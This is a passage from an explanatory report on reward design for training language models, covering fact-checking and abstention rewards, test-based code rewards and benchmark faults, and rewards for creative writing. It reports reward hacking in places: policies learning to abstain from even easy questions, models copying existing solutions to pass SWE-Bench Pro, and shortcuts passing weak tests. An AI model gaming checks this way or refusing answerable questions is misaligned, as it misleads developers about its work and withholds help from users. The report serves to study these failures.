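The contradiction check reduced errors the most and reduced helpfulness only a little, while VeriScore alone reduced helpfulness a lot. This comparison doesn't show that a single verdict works better than the three-part reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues designed, because the VeriScore condition lacked the term that had restored helpfulness in their experiment. Using the rating of overall quality as the reward made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised an answer's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

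In principle, an all-or-nothing reward should discourage detail even more than rewarding the share of claims that are true. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being true, an answer with two claims is free of errors 81% of the time and one with ten claims only 35% of the time. Biographies did shrink from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the policy mostly removed false claims, and the number of correct ones only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. This result depended on the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. When the researchers weakened it too much, the policy learned to write short, uninformative answers.

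The contradiction check also misses invented details that no retrieved page mentions. The checker finds no contradiction, so the answer keeps its full reward. The researchers counted unsupported claims as errors in their tests, so the results suggest that the policy didn't exploit this gap much, though it might in a longer training run.

### Rewarding a model for abstaining

For short questions, a developer usually has a reference answer and needs to decide how to score "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing because most tests give zero to both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way.

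A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k*. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

$$p-k(1-p)$$

from answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1+*k*). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 3 × 0.4, or −0.6, so it should abstain. With no penalty it expects 0.6, so it should guess. To set a threshold *t*, the developer makes the penalty *t*/(1−*t*), so a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues proposed this rule for tests, with the threshold stated in each question.

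*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar rule as a training reward, with a penalty of 1. It also tested other rewards for abstaining, which change the threshold. The table shows results on CRAG, a set of factual questions, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could read retrieved web pages. The shares of correct answers and abstentions are partly calculated from the published scores.

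| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| −1, the same as a wrong answer | 0% | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The policy responded much as the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they measured success as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the quantity that reward optimizes. A medical service might well prefer the reward in the last row.

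Training also helped when the model had no web pages to read. On average across four sets of questions, wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while correct answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. With pages available, a 70-billion-parameter model improved less, with wrong answers falling from 28.6% to 21.0%.

### When the policy stops answering

Penalties can also teach a model to abstain from everything. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 often do this, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how.

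A model can learn to stop answering even easy questions if answering every training question would lose points on average. Penalties on hard questions make it less likely to answer, and because the same parameters control its behavior on easy questions, it answers fewer of those too. Once it almost never answers, it has few chances to learn that answering easy questions earns points. The KL penalty's pull toward the starting policy weakens by the same factor, so it doesn't prevent this. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero toward zero, which looks like progress on a training chart.

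In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering a set of easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. The model still got 94% to 97% of these questions right when the researchers made it answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000. The researchers chose a mix of questions in which answering everything would lose points, so the experiment doesn't show how often models stop answering easy questions in practice.

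Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided the problem because its training questions came with retrieved pages or otherwise made it easier to earn reward by answering. But the problem did occur in one of TruthRL's own tests, where simple rules graded the answers instead of a language model. The trained model abstained about 96% of the time and got nothing right. Simple rules may reject a correct answer because of its wording, so answering earns less reward than it should.

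The training algorithm can also change the penalty without the developer noticing. The widely used GRPO algorithm samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. When 15 of 16 samples abstain, the rescaled reward for the one answer is about 3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, whether the developer set the penalty at 1, 3 or 9. The threshold for answering is then 50%, so the model that was 60% sure learns to guess despite the penalty of 3.

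One remedy is to adjust the reward for each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 1 − *p* for abstaining, where *p* is the model's estimated chance of being right. It also lowers the reward for abstaining when the policy begins to collapse.

Che and colleagues instead require an answer to every question during training, along with a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. With *Y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

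$$\alpha Y+1-(Y-c)^2.$$

The squared term rewards accurate confidence. Only after training does the developer apply a threshold, replacing low-confidence answers with "I don't know". The bonus α for being right must exceed 1. Without a bonus, a model that is always wrong with zero confidence would score 1, while one that is right 40% of the time with 40% confidence would average only 0.76. In three runs with α set to 2, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so they didn't test whether a model can learn to state it reliably in words.

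### How often the automatic checkers are wrong

All these rewards depend on a checker, which usually makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84% of the claims, while the two people had initially agreed on 78%. On the claims where both people agreed, VeriScore was correct for 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it rarely rewards an unsupported claim but often penalizes a supported one. At those rates, an answer with a measured precision of 35% would have a true precision of about 57%.

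Most of the difficulty seems to be in finding evidence. VeriScore treats a true claim as false when it can't find support for it. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, measured precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the training methods changed. Rewards based on such verdicts favor well-documented facts over obscure ones. Checkers can also accept a false claim because a web page repeats it, and an audit that relies on similar evidence may miss the error.

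More elaborate checkers have similar problems. The fact-checker in *DeepFact* (2026), built for research reports, sometimes misses critical evidence, misreads a closely related source, or fails to check a specialized detail within a long sentence.

Splitting an answer into claims introduces fewer errors, though results vary. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original answer and 13 that were unclear out of context. The splitter in *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) left out 5.9% of statements. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes a subtler failure, where the splitter changes a false statement into a true one, so the answer passes the check. Two VeriScore runs on the same answer extracted identical claims less than half the time.

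Human experts are also an imperfect standard. In *KnowMT-Bench*, three experts compared claims with reference answers, and their pairwise agreement (kappa) was between 0.60 and 0.63.

### What a fact check leaves out

An answer can mislead without containing any false claims. Suppose a user asks about paracetamol, and the answer says that it relieves pain, reduces fever and is available without a prescription. All three claims are true, so the answer scores 1.0, but it doesn't mention that an overdose can cause fatal liver damage. A detail term like the one in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward doesn't solve this, because it counts facts regardless of their importance.

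To catch such omissions, a checker needs a reference for what the answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a list of facts prepared before training with a conventional reward model and a length penalty. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) tests automatic methods for finding missing facts. A language model judged whether those methods had worked correctly, and its judgments matched human judgments 81.3% of the time. Either approach would catch the missing warning only if the warning appeared in its sources.

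Fact checks can also fail on disputed questions. Historians disagree, for example, about whether Richard III had his nephews killed in the Tower of London. A checker that looks for support could find pages that back either answer and accept both, while one that looks for contradictions could reject both. Jain and colleagues let people mark a sentence as disputed, but counted disputed sentences as inaccurate. A reward based on the same rule would reasonably penalize a flat statement that Richard was guilty, but it could also penalize a fair account of the case against him. Developers need a separate label for answers that describe a disagreement accurately.

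Fact checks measure truthfulness, not honesty. Rewards for abstaining come closer to measuring honesty, because a model earns the most reward by answering only when it is likely to be right. But they penalize a sincere mistake as much as an invented answer.

FAITH (2026), another method that Amatya and colleagues reran, is meant to tell these cases apart. It samples several answers to each training question and uses their consistency to estimate whether the model knows the fact and whether its answer reflects that knowledge, then bases the reward on both estimates. In the rerun, which left out one stage of the method, the model often gave one-word answers, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by about 25 points. Even a successful version would have to treat consistency as evidence of belief, but a model would also be consistent if it had learned to repeat a popular misconception because people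 like to hear it.

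## Rewarding code that runs: tests, human judgment and learned scores

A computer can check code by running it, while an automatic fact-checker has to find evidence for a claim. But running is a low standard, because a program that does nothing also runs. A developer who wants to reward good code has to choose among four properties, and the more useful ones are harder to measure.

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The developer has two tests: the median of 3, 1 and 2 should be 2, and the median of 5 alone should be 5.

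| Property | How to check it | A function that has this property but not the next |
|---|---|---|
| It runs | Run it and see whether it crashes | Returns the first number in the list |
| It passes the tests | Run the tests | Sorts the list and returns the number at the middle position, which gives 3 instead of 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| It does what the user asked | More thorough tests, or expert review | Works for every list, but takes forty lines to do what Python's standard library does in one |
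| A maintainer would accept it | Review by a maintainer, or against a maintainer's criteria | – |

A maintainer is a developer who decides which changes a software project accepts, or "merges".

### Computing a reward from tests

To reward code for running, the developer only needs to know whether the compiler or the program reported an error. Rewarding code for correct results requires unit tests, short programs that call the code with a known input and compare the result with the expected one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal version of such a reward function. The function saves the policy's code and the tests in a temporary folder and runs them. It returns 0 if any test fails or the run takes longer than three seconds, and 1 otherwise. A production system also needs an isolated environment without network access, because it will run code that nobody has read.

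Changes to an existing project need two sets of tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets used in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from Python projects, and the model sees neither. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the model has fixed the problem. The second passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which shows that the fix hasn't broken anything they cover.

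An all-or-nothing reward gives a weak policy little to learn from. If the policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts and the developer samples 16 programs, all 16 fail 85% of the time. Such a group provides no learning signal for GRPO, because all the rewards are equal. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes several kinds of partial credit. For example, CodeRL (2022) used graded penalties, and PPO-Coder (2023) added a reward for structural similarity to a reference solution. Masud and colleagues recommend keeping such terms secondary to the final tests.

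A weak policy may even learn more from static checking, which looks for defects without running the code, than from tests. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) trained DiffuCoder, a model that generates code by diffusion, with several rewards. The model scored 53.9 on the HumanEval benchmark when trained with the test-based reward and 67.1 with static checking. The gain was less than a point on two other benchmarks. The study attributes the advantage to settings where the policy rarely earns the test-based reward, so the result may not carry over to stronger policies.

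### Why tests displaced learned scores

Developers of general chatbots usually train a reward model, but *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) observes that training for code generation avoids reward models and relies on running the code. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) lists Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 as models trained with feedback from running code.

The main advantage of tests is that their results aren't affected by how convincing the code looks. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, trained models to choose the correct program from a pair. Two of the models chose correctly 63.0% and 59.5% of the time on code without comments. With comments included, their accuracy fell to 59.1% and 53.3%, although comments don't change what a program does. The models had trained on code without comments, so unfamiliarity may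 explain part of the drop. Unlike a learned score, a test result also doesn't depend on which scoring model the developer uses.

### When wrong programs pass

A test-based reward is only as good as its tests. Suppose that a policy writes 100 programs for a problem. Twenty are right and pass, and a tenth of the 80 wrong ones pass too. That makes 28 passing programs, of which 8, or 29%, are wrong. In general, if a share *p* of programs is right and a share *a* of the wrong ones passes, the wrong share of the passing programs is

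$$\frac{(1-p)\,a}{p+(1-p)\,a}.$$

The same tests do more harm on harder problems. If only 2% of the programs are right, 83% of those that pass are wrong.

The 20 right programs and the 8 wrong ones all earn the same reward, so under the objective described at the start, their probabilities rise by the same factor. If training succeeds completely, the pass rate rises from 28% to 100%, but the share of right programs rises only from 20% to 71%. The outcome can be worse, because a policy learns from many problems at once. A shortcut that passes weak tests on hundreds of problems earns reward on all of them, while a correct solution usually has to be specific to its problem.

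More tests help if they cover different cases. A second set that caught 90% of the remaining wrong programs would cut their share of passing programs from 29% to about 4%. But people tend to overlook the same cases. In the median example, another ten tests on lists of odd length would catch nothing new.

Many developers let a language model write the tests, with mixed results. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a 4-billion-parameter model to write tests for training a 14-billion-parameter one, with gains comparable to those from ground-truth labels. In *ATGen* (2025), however, the reward for passing tests stopped rising when a weaker model wrote them. Paul and colleagues warn that many methods for writing tests rely on circular agreement. If the model that writes the tests shares the policy's misconception about medians, its tests will accept the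 wrong function and reject a correct one.

A policy can also pass tests without solving the problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied existing solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes precautions against this, such as blocking network access and removing each project's later history.

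### When correct programs fail

Tests can be too strict as well as too weak. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution with another name failed.
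- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description concerned a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

These percentages cover only problems that a strong model found difficult. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", had earlier estimated its error rate at 5% to 10%.

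SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that human reviewers judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, and a review with AI agents found 200. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. In 9.4% of all tasks, the fault that human reviewers chose most often was that the tests checked too little, while the agents found this fault in 4.1%.

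The high scores on SWE-bench Verified are therefore hard to interpret. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a top score of 97.0% as of September 2026. On 500 problems that would be 15 failures, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. It may have guessed the missing requirements or, since the projects are public, memorized them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 nearly impossible problems, and in one case its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention.

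In training, strict tests reward this kind of guessing and penalize correct work. If the tests in the earlier example also rejected half of the right programs, 10 right programs and 8 wrong ones would pass, so 44% of the rewarded programs would be wrong.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found fewer wrongful rejections. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches (proposed changes) that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and found valid patches for only 1 of the 27 problems involved. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because METR's sample was small and came from 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects, while OpenAI had deliberately picked problems with many failures. A faulty test also causes no wrongful rejection if the patch it rejects is wrong anyway.

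### How well people judge code

Where tests are missing or faulty, people could judge the code instead. They need the right expertise, which is why HelpSteer2 left code out. Liu and colleagues measured how well programmers judge code by asking eighteen developers, nearly all with more than two years' experience, to compare pairs of short programs. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority view was compared with the right answer. The researchers determined the right answers by running extensive tests for correctness, counting processor instructions for efficiency, and using a vulnerability detector for security.

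The published accuracy was 84.9% for correctness, 74.9% for efficiency and 59.7% for security. These figures give half credit for undecided pairs, so the underlying results can be recovered:

| Which program is... | Right | Undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct? | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| faster? | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| more secure? | 22.7% | 74.0% | 3.3% |

When the developers chose a program as the correct one, they were right 93% of the time. They did badly on security mainly because they saw no difference between the programs, so their labels would teach a reward model little. Efficiency labels could harm the model more, because 22% of the choices were wrong. No developer reported low confidence on any of the three tasks.

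These labels were also expensive. Developers spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each pair, and three judgments cost about $6.10 at California's minimum wage. The best language model in that 2024 study chose the correct program only 68.9% of the time, but models have become much better at programming since then.

The developers could test the programs by hand, and their notes suggest that this made them more confident about correctness than about speed or security. Being able to test a program doesn't guarantee an accurate judgment, though. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment could also run tests, and they still approved many wrong programs.

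Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BigCodeArena*, built a website where users compare models' code by running it. A user enters a request, and two anonymous models write programs. The site runs both and shows the results at the same moment, so that users don't favor the faster model. The user can click through the resulting web page or game and edit the code before voting. The researchers collected about 4,700 votes from conversations in which the code had run.

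They then asked 15 language models to predict these votes (for either program or a tie), with and without the programs' output. The output improved accuracy for 13 of them, including GPT-4o (from 54.6% to 63.8%) and Qwen2.5-VL-72B (from 58.7% to 66.2%). One model's accuracy fell from 57.3% to 46.8%, so a developer can't assume that every judge will make good use of screenshots.

This gain arose partly because the voters had seen the output, so a judge without it lacked the evidence behind their choices. The experiment doesn't measure how much running the code improves people's own judgment. Running a program for a few minutes will show whether a page looks right, but probably won't reveal a security hole or an error that occurs once in a thousand uses.

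### What learned scores add

Learned scores can cover code that a developer can't test. Paul and colleagues point out that tests require code that runs by itself, while most real code depends on other software. They collected more than 350,000 comparisons, many of them from changes that projects on GitHub had merged, and trained reward models to score five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. Existing reward models had shown limited ability to score anything but correctness.

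Readability also involves taste. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) defines four kinds of preference, including readability and complexity, that don't affect whether code is correct. The better choice depends on the programmer's experience, the project and the rules of the industry. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) presents reward models trained on human comparisons as a way to capture such qualities. But a developer who pools comparisons from many projects will train the policy toward an average style that may suit none of them.

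A learned score can also distinguish between two programs that both pass or both fail. Shum and colleagues compared learned and test-based rewards in training. Their reward model, SWE-RM, takes the full record of an agent's work on a problem and estimates the probability that the agent solved it. A policy trained with SWE-RM solved 3 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than its counterpart trained with test-based feedback. Using SWE-RM to choose the best of 32 attempts raised another model's score from 67.0% to 74.6%.

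SWE-RM learned to predict test results. The researchers labeled its training data by running tests and measured its success with the tests of SWE-bench Verified, and nothing in the comparison rewarded readable code. The result therefore doesn't show that human judgment is better than tests. SWE-RM's advantage probably comes from giving partial credit to near misses.

The study also shows that a developer could easily pick the wrong reward model by checking only how well it selects the best attempt. Two early versions did this almost equally well, improving results by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training went smoothly with the first and collapsed with the second. The second was worse at separating successful attempts from failed ones overall, and its probabilities were about three times less accurate. These weaknesses matter more in training because the policy learns from every score, while selection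 only requires the highest-scoring attempt to be a good one.

Tests and a learned score can be combined by applying the score only to programs that pass the tests. Posterior-GRPO (2025) works this way, and Masud and colleagues cite it and recommend the approach for secondary goals. Elegant code that fails the tests earns no reward, though any fault in the tests still affects which programs are rewarded.

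### Grading by whether a maintainer would merge

METR measured how often maintainers would reject patches that pass the tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

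Maintainers rejected some patches over style or project standards, but others for breaking other code or failing to fix the problem, which the tests should have caught. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after feedback. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The 68% figure is also a reason for caution in using maintainers' decisions as labels, because a single decision is evidently very noisy.

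The coding company Cognition tried to turn maintainers' standards into explicit criteria. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark whose tasks come from maintainers of open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each one. It combines several kinds of check:

| What the maintainer wants to know | Check |
|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | Run hidden tests |
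| Do the model's own tests detect the problem? | Run them on the old code, where they should fail |
| Does the change stay within the task? | Limit which files and how many lines it may alter |
| Is the code readable and in the project's style? | A language model reviews it against written criteria |

For some complex tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to match the names in the solution, which avoids failures like the one over `get_annotation`.

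Some criteria are blockers: a maintainer would refuse a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. This avoids the flaw in the medical rubric described earlier, where an answer with a dangerous dose still scored 0.81.

Ordinary tests can miss flaws in code that produces the right output. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to add a function to print every warning in a program. For warnings of several lines, it used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. A blocker caught this, but a test of the output would pass because the output is identical. If someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there.

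Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) added more blockers and put more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a prompt reports a bug that also exists in a related part of the code, the model should fix it in both places. At the launch in October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. A solution that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the score is not the percentage of changes that maintainers would merge.

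The criteria may also be stricter than real maintainers are. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the project's original change, often because reviewers had found subtle errors in the original. Outsiders can't easily check the criteria, since Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the earlier version "Not enough info".

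Such grading would be expensive to use as a training reward. At 40 hours per task, 10,000 tasks would take 400,000 hours, or about 200 people working for a year. A developer could have language models write the criteria instead, but would need maintainers to check a sample of them. As with other rubrics, the policy could learn to exploit the judge.

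## Rewarding creativity: whose taste, and variety across answers

A developer who wants to reward creative writing has to rely on people's opinions, because there are no tests to run or sources to consult. Psychologists have worked with the same kind of evidence for decades. Most call a product creative if it is both original and valuable. This excludes a random string of words, which has no value, and a clear recipe for toast, which isn't original. Some add surprise as a third condition, as Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues do in *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025).

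Psychologists often measure creativity by *consensual assessment*, a method Teresa Amabile proposed in 1982. A researcher gives a set of poems to several people who know poetry. Each judge works alone, reads the poems in a different order, and rates them relative to one another, using their own idea of creativity. If the judges agree closely, the researcher treats each poem's average rating as a measure of its creativity. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) cites Amabile's finding that expert writers agree closely when they rank poetry and prose.

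Little of this applies when a crowd worker compares two stories for a reward model. The worker still judges alone and compares texts with each other, but may rarely read fiction and usually records which story is better overall, not which is more original. (Open Assistant is an exception, since its volunteers rated creativity separately.) Two stories are also too few to show whether an idea is common, so a twist may seem fresh to the worker even if it appears in half of the policy's other stories.

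Developers also often select for agreement between judges, whereas Amabile's method treats it as evidence that supports the measurement. Ismayilzada and colleagues assembled more than 200,000 human answers to over 30 psychological tests of creativity. Between two and 75 people rated each answer, which is closer to Amabile's method than most training data. But the researchers dropped raters whose scores carried little information, then trained only on answers whose raters fully agreed. They acknowledge that this may hide real differences in taste.

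*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that the 11 professional evaluators for WritingPreferenceBench spent eight hours learning a shared rubric before they rated creativity, style and emotional resonance. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text. Agreement among judges who trained together like this is partly a result of the training.

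### Learning from readers' votes

The easiest labels to collect are votes that readers have already cast. LitBench takes its labels from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to a prompt and others upvote the ones they like. Fein and colleagues built 43,827 training pairs from stories posted before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from later ones.

Votes also reflect timing and length, so the researchers selected pairs to control for both. Every story needed at least 10 upvotes. An older story has had longer to collect votes, so the winner of each pair had to be the newer one. Longer stories won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length didn't predict the winner. These rules mattered more than the number of pairs. Without the timing rule, a small reward model trained on far more pairs never got above about 65% accuracy on the test.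 Without the length rule, accuracy leveled off at 70%, and the model was strongly biased toward longer stories.

The best reward models trained on the final dataset predicted 78% of the test votes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, predicted 73%. Having a reward model write out its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%.

The advantage was much smaller on stories written by language models, which are what a reward model scores in training. Fein and colleagues generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and asked 46 crowd workers to compare the story that the reward model ranked highest with the one it ranked lowest. The workers chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked one 41%. The researchers conclude that the reward model generalizes, and it did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which performed at chance. But 16 points is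 a small gap between the first and last of 64 stories. Either the stories hardly differed in quality, or the reward model's scores had little to do with what these readers liked.

Reddit's users are also disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, so the reward model mostly learned their taste. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a model fine-tuned on Reddit votes as its reference judge, and cautions that agreement with this judge doesn't show that people would find the writing good.

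### Learning from writers' edits

Professional writers can show what they value by editing a text. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that experts had edited, and treated each edited version as better than the original. The experts had also scored both versions from 1 to 10. The two versions differ only where the writer saw a problem, so each pair gives more specific information than a choice between two unrelated stories.

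The researchers tested their reward model on five sets of pairs. The table compares its accuracy with that of two general language models and Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text.

| Pairs | Who judged | Reward model | GPT-4o | o3 | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI paragraphs | Experts | 99.8% | 7.5% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Stories by people and by AI | Experts | 80.6% | 56.2% | 85.4% | 72.6% |
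| AI drafts and edited versions | Experts | 72.6% | 37.8% | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| Paragraphs by two human writers | Experts | 67.3% | 47.7% | 67.5% | 47.3% |
| AI answers from LM Arena | Crowd | 51.0% | 55.4% | 59.6% | 48.4% |

The reward model's average of 74.3% was the best of any system tested, but the first row inflates it. The experts in that row always preferred the human paragraph, so a detector that could only tell human from AI writing would get a perfect score. When both writers were human, o3 did as well as the reward model, even though o3 had not been trained on edits.

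In the last row, the reward model trained on experts' edits did no better than chance at predicting the votes of ordinary users of LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that these votes are noisy and cover a wider range of requests. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because o3's 59.6% accuracy on 1,959 pairs is far above chance, so the votes contain a consistent preference that the reward model missed. The qualities experts edit for seem largely different from those lay readers vote for. *EnGRICH* (2026) still uses both LitBench and these LM Arena pairs to test reward models, and a developer who picks only one of them is also choosing whose taste to measure.

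Experts agreed with the reward model more often on new text. The researchers generated 20 edited versions of each of 100 AI drafts and kept the highest-scoring version of each. Nine professional writers ranked these versions against the original drafts and randomly chosen edits. The highest-scoring versions had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edits and 2.26 for the drafts. Across all pairs, the experts preferred the higher-scoring text 66% of the time. An individual expert did so 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than 3 points.

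### When qualified judges disagree

More recent projects have also hired experts, and their reward models have reached similar accuracy. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations that professional screenwriters had compared. The model agreed with the screenwriters on 68% of 500 test pairs. The project also added synthetic pairs on which several language models had all chosen the same story. Synthetic pairs are cheaper, but they can only teach preferences that those language models already share.

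An accuracy of 68% may be close to the most that such labels allow. If three-quarters of screenwriters preferred the same story in each pair, a reward model that always picked that story would match a randomly chosen screenwriter's label only 75% of the time. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three expert annotators compared 500 pairs of stories and agreed only moderately.

A majority vote doesn't solve the problem when opinion is nearly even. If 52% of readers prefer story A, a panel of three chooses A 53% of the time, so a second panel would reverse the label about half the time. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) calls such a vote "a fragile artifact" of the particular annotators and recommends recording the distribution of their preferences.

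For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended requests and compare the two answers in each of 500 pairs. Scores from reward models, language-model judges and ordinary language models all correlated less well with the average human rating on answers that divided the annotators, and also among answers that people had rated about equally.

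Part of this drop is probably a statistical effect. If the answers in a group all have similar average ratings, even small errors in a model's scores will scramble their order, so the correlation falls although the model is no worse. But this still causes a problem in practice, because when people like two answers equally, a reward model often gives one a higher score, and training then favors it for no good reason.

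### What a list of criteria leaves out

A developer could try to describe good writing in a rubric and have a language model apply it. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of people's taste this approach captures. Their dataset covers 2.8 million texts in seven fields and uses decisions people had made for their own reasons, such as upvotes, book deals and magazine editors' selections.

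They compared three kinds of model that predict these decisions. The first uses only checks that a program can run, such as counting words. The second adds criteria that a language model applies, such as whether a story uses words economically. The third also reads the text itself, so it can learn preferences that nobody has put into words. The difference in how well the second and third models predict the decisions shows how much the criteria miss.

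In code, mathematics, journalism and law, the criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference. In a group of fields that includes creative writing, they captured between 61% and 85%. The researchers searched for criteria with four methods and estimated the value of those they hadn't found, so the shortfall is unlikely to be due to a short search. They don't claim that all of it is unspoken expertise.

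The criteria predicted the selections of editors and juries best and the votes of large communities worst. A rubric may therefore be better suited to imitating a magazine editor than to pleasing a crowd. Spangher and colleagues also found that putting more emphasis on the stated criteria made a model lose more of the unstated preference.

### Why one label per answer cannot capture originality

A reward model takes only one prompt and one answer as input, so it couldn't reward variety across answers even if it scored each one perfectly. Whether an answer is original depends partly on what else the policy writes.

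Scoring each answer separately can't reward a policy for varying its answers. Suppose a river, a thief and a candle are equally good metaphors for time, and each scores 0.5. A policy that always uses the river earns an average reward of 0.5, and so does a policy that uses each metaphor a third of the time. Yet two answers from the second policy use different metaphors two-thirds of the time, while two from the first never do.

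The KL penalty described at the start only weakly discourages a policy from dropping metaphors it used before training. Suppose the river scores 0.55, the other two metaphors score 0.5 each, and the policy initially uses all three equally often. With λ at 0.02, training raises the river's share from 33% to 86%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.05 means that only 51% of annotators prefer the river to either alternative. Those annotators may be right that the river is slightly better, but they never said they wanted to read it almost every time.

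### How similar the answers are

Jiang and colleagues measured this loss of variety by collecting 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They compared each pair of answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced exactly the same motto for a social media page.

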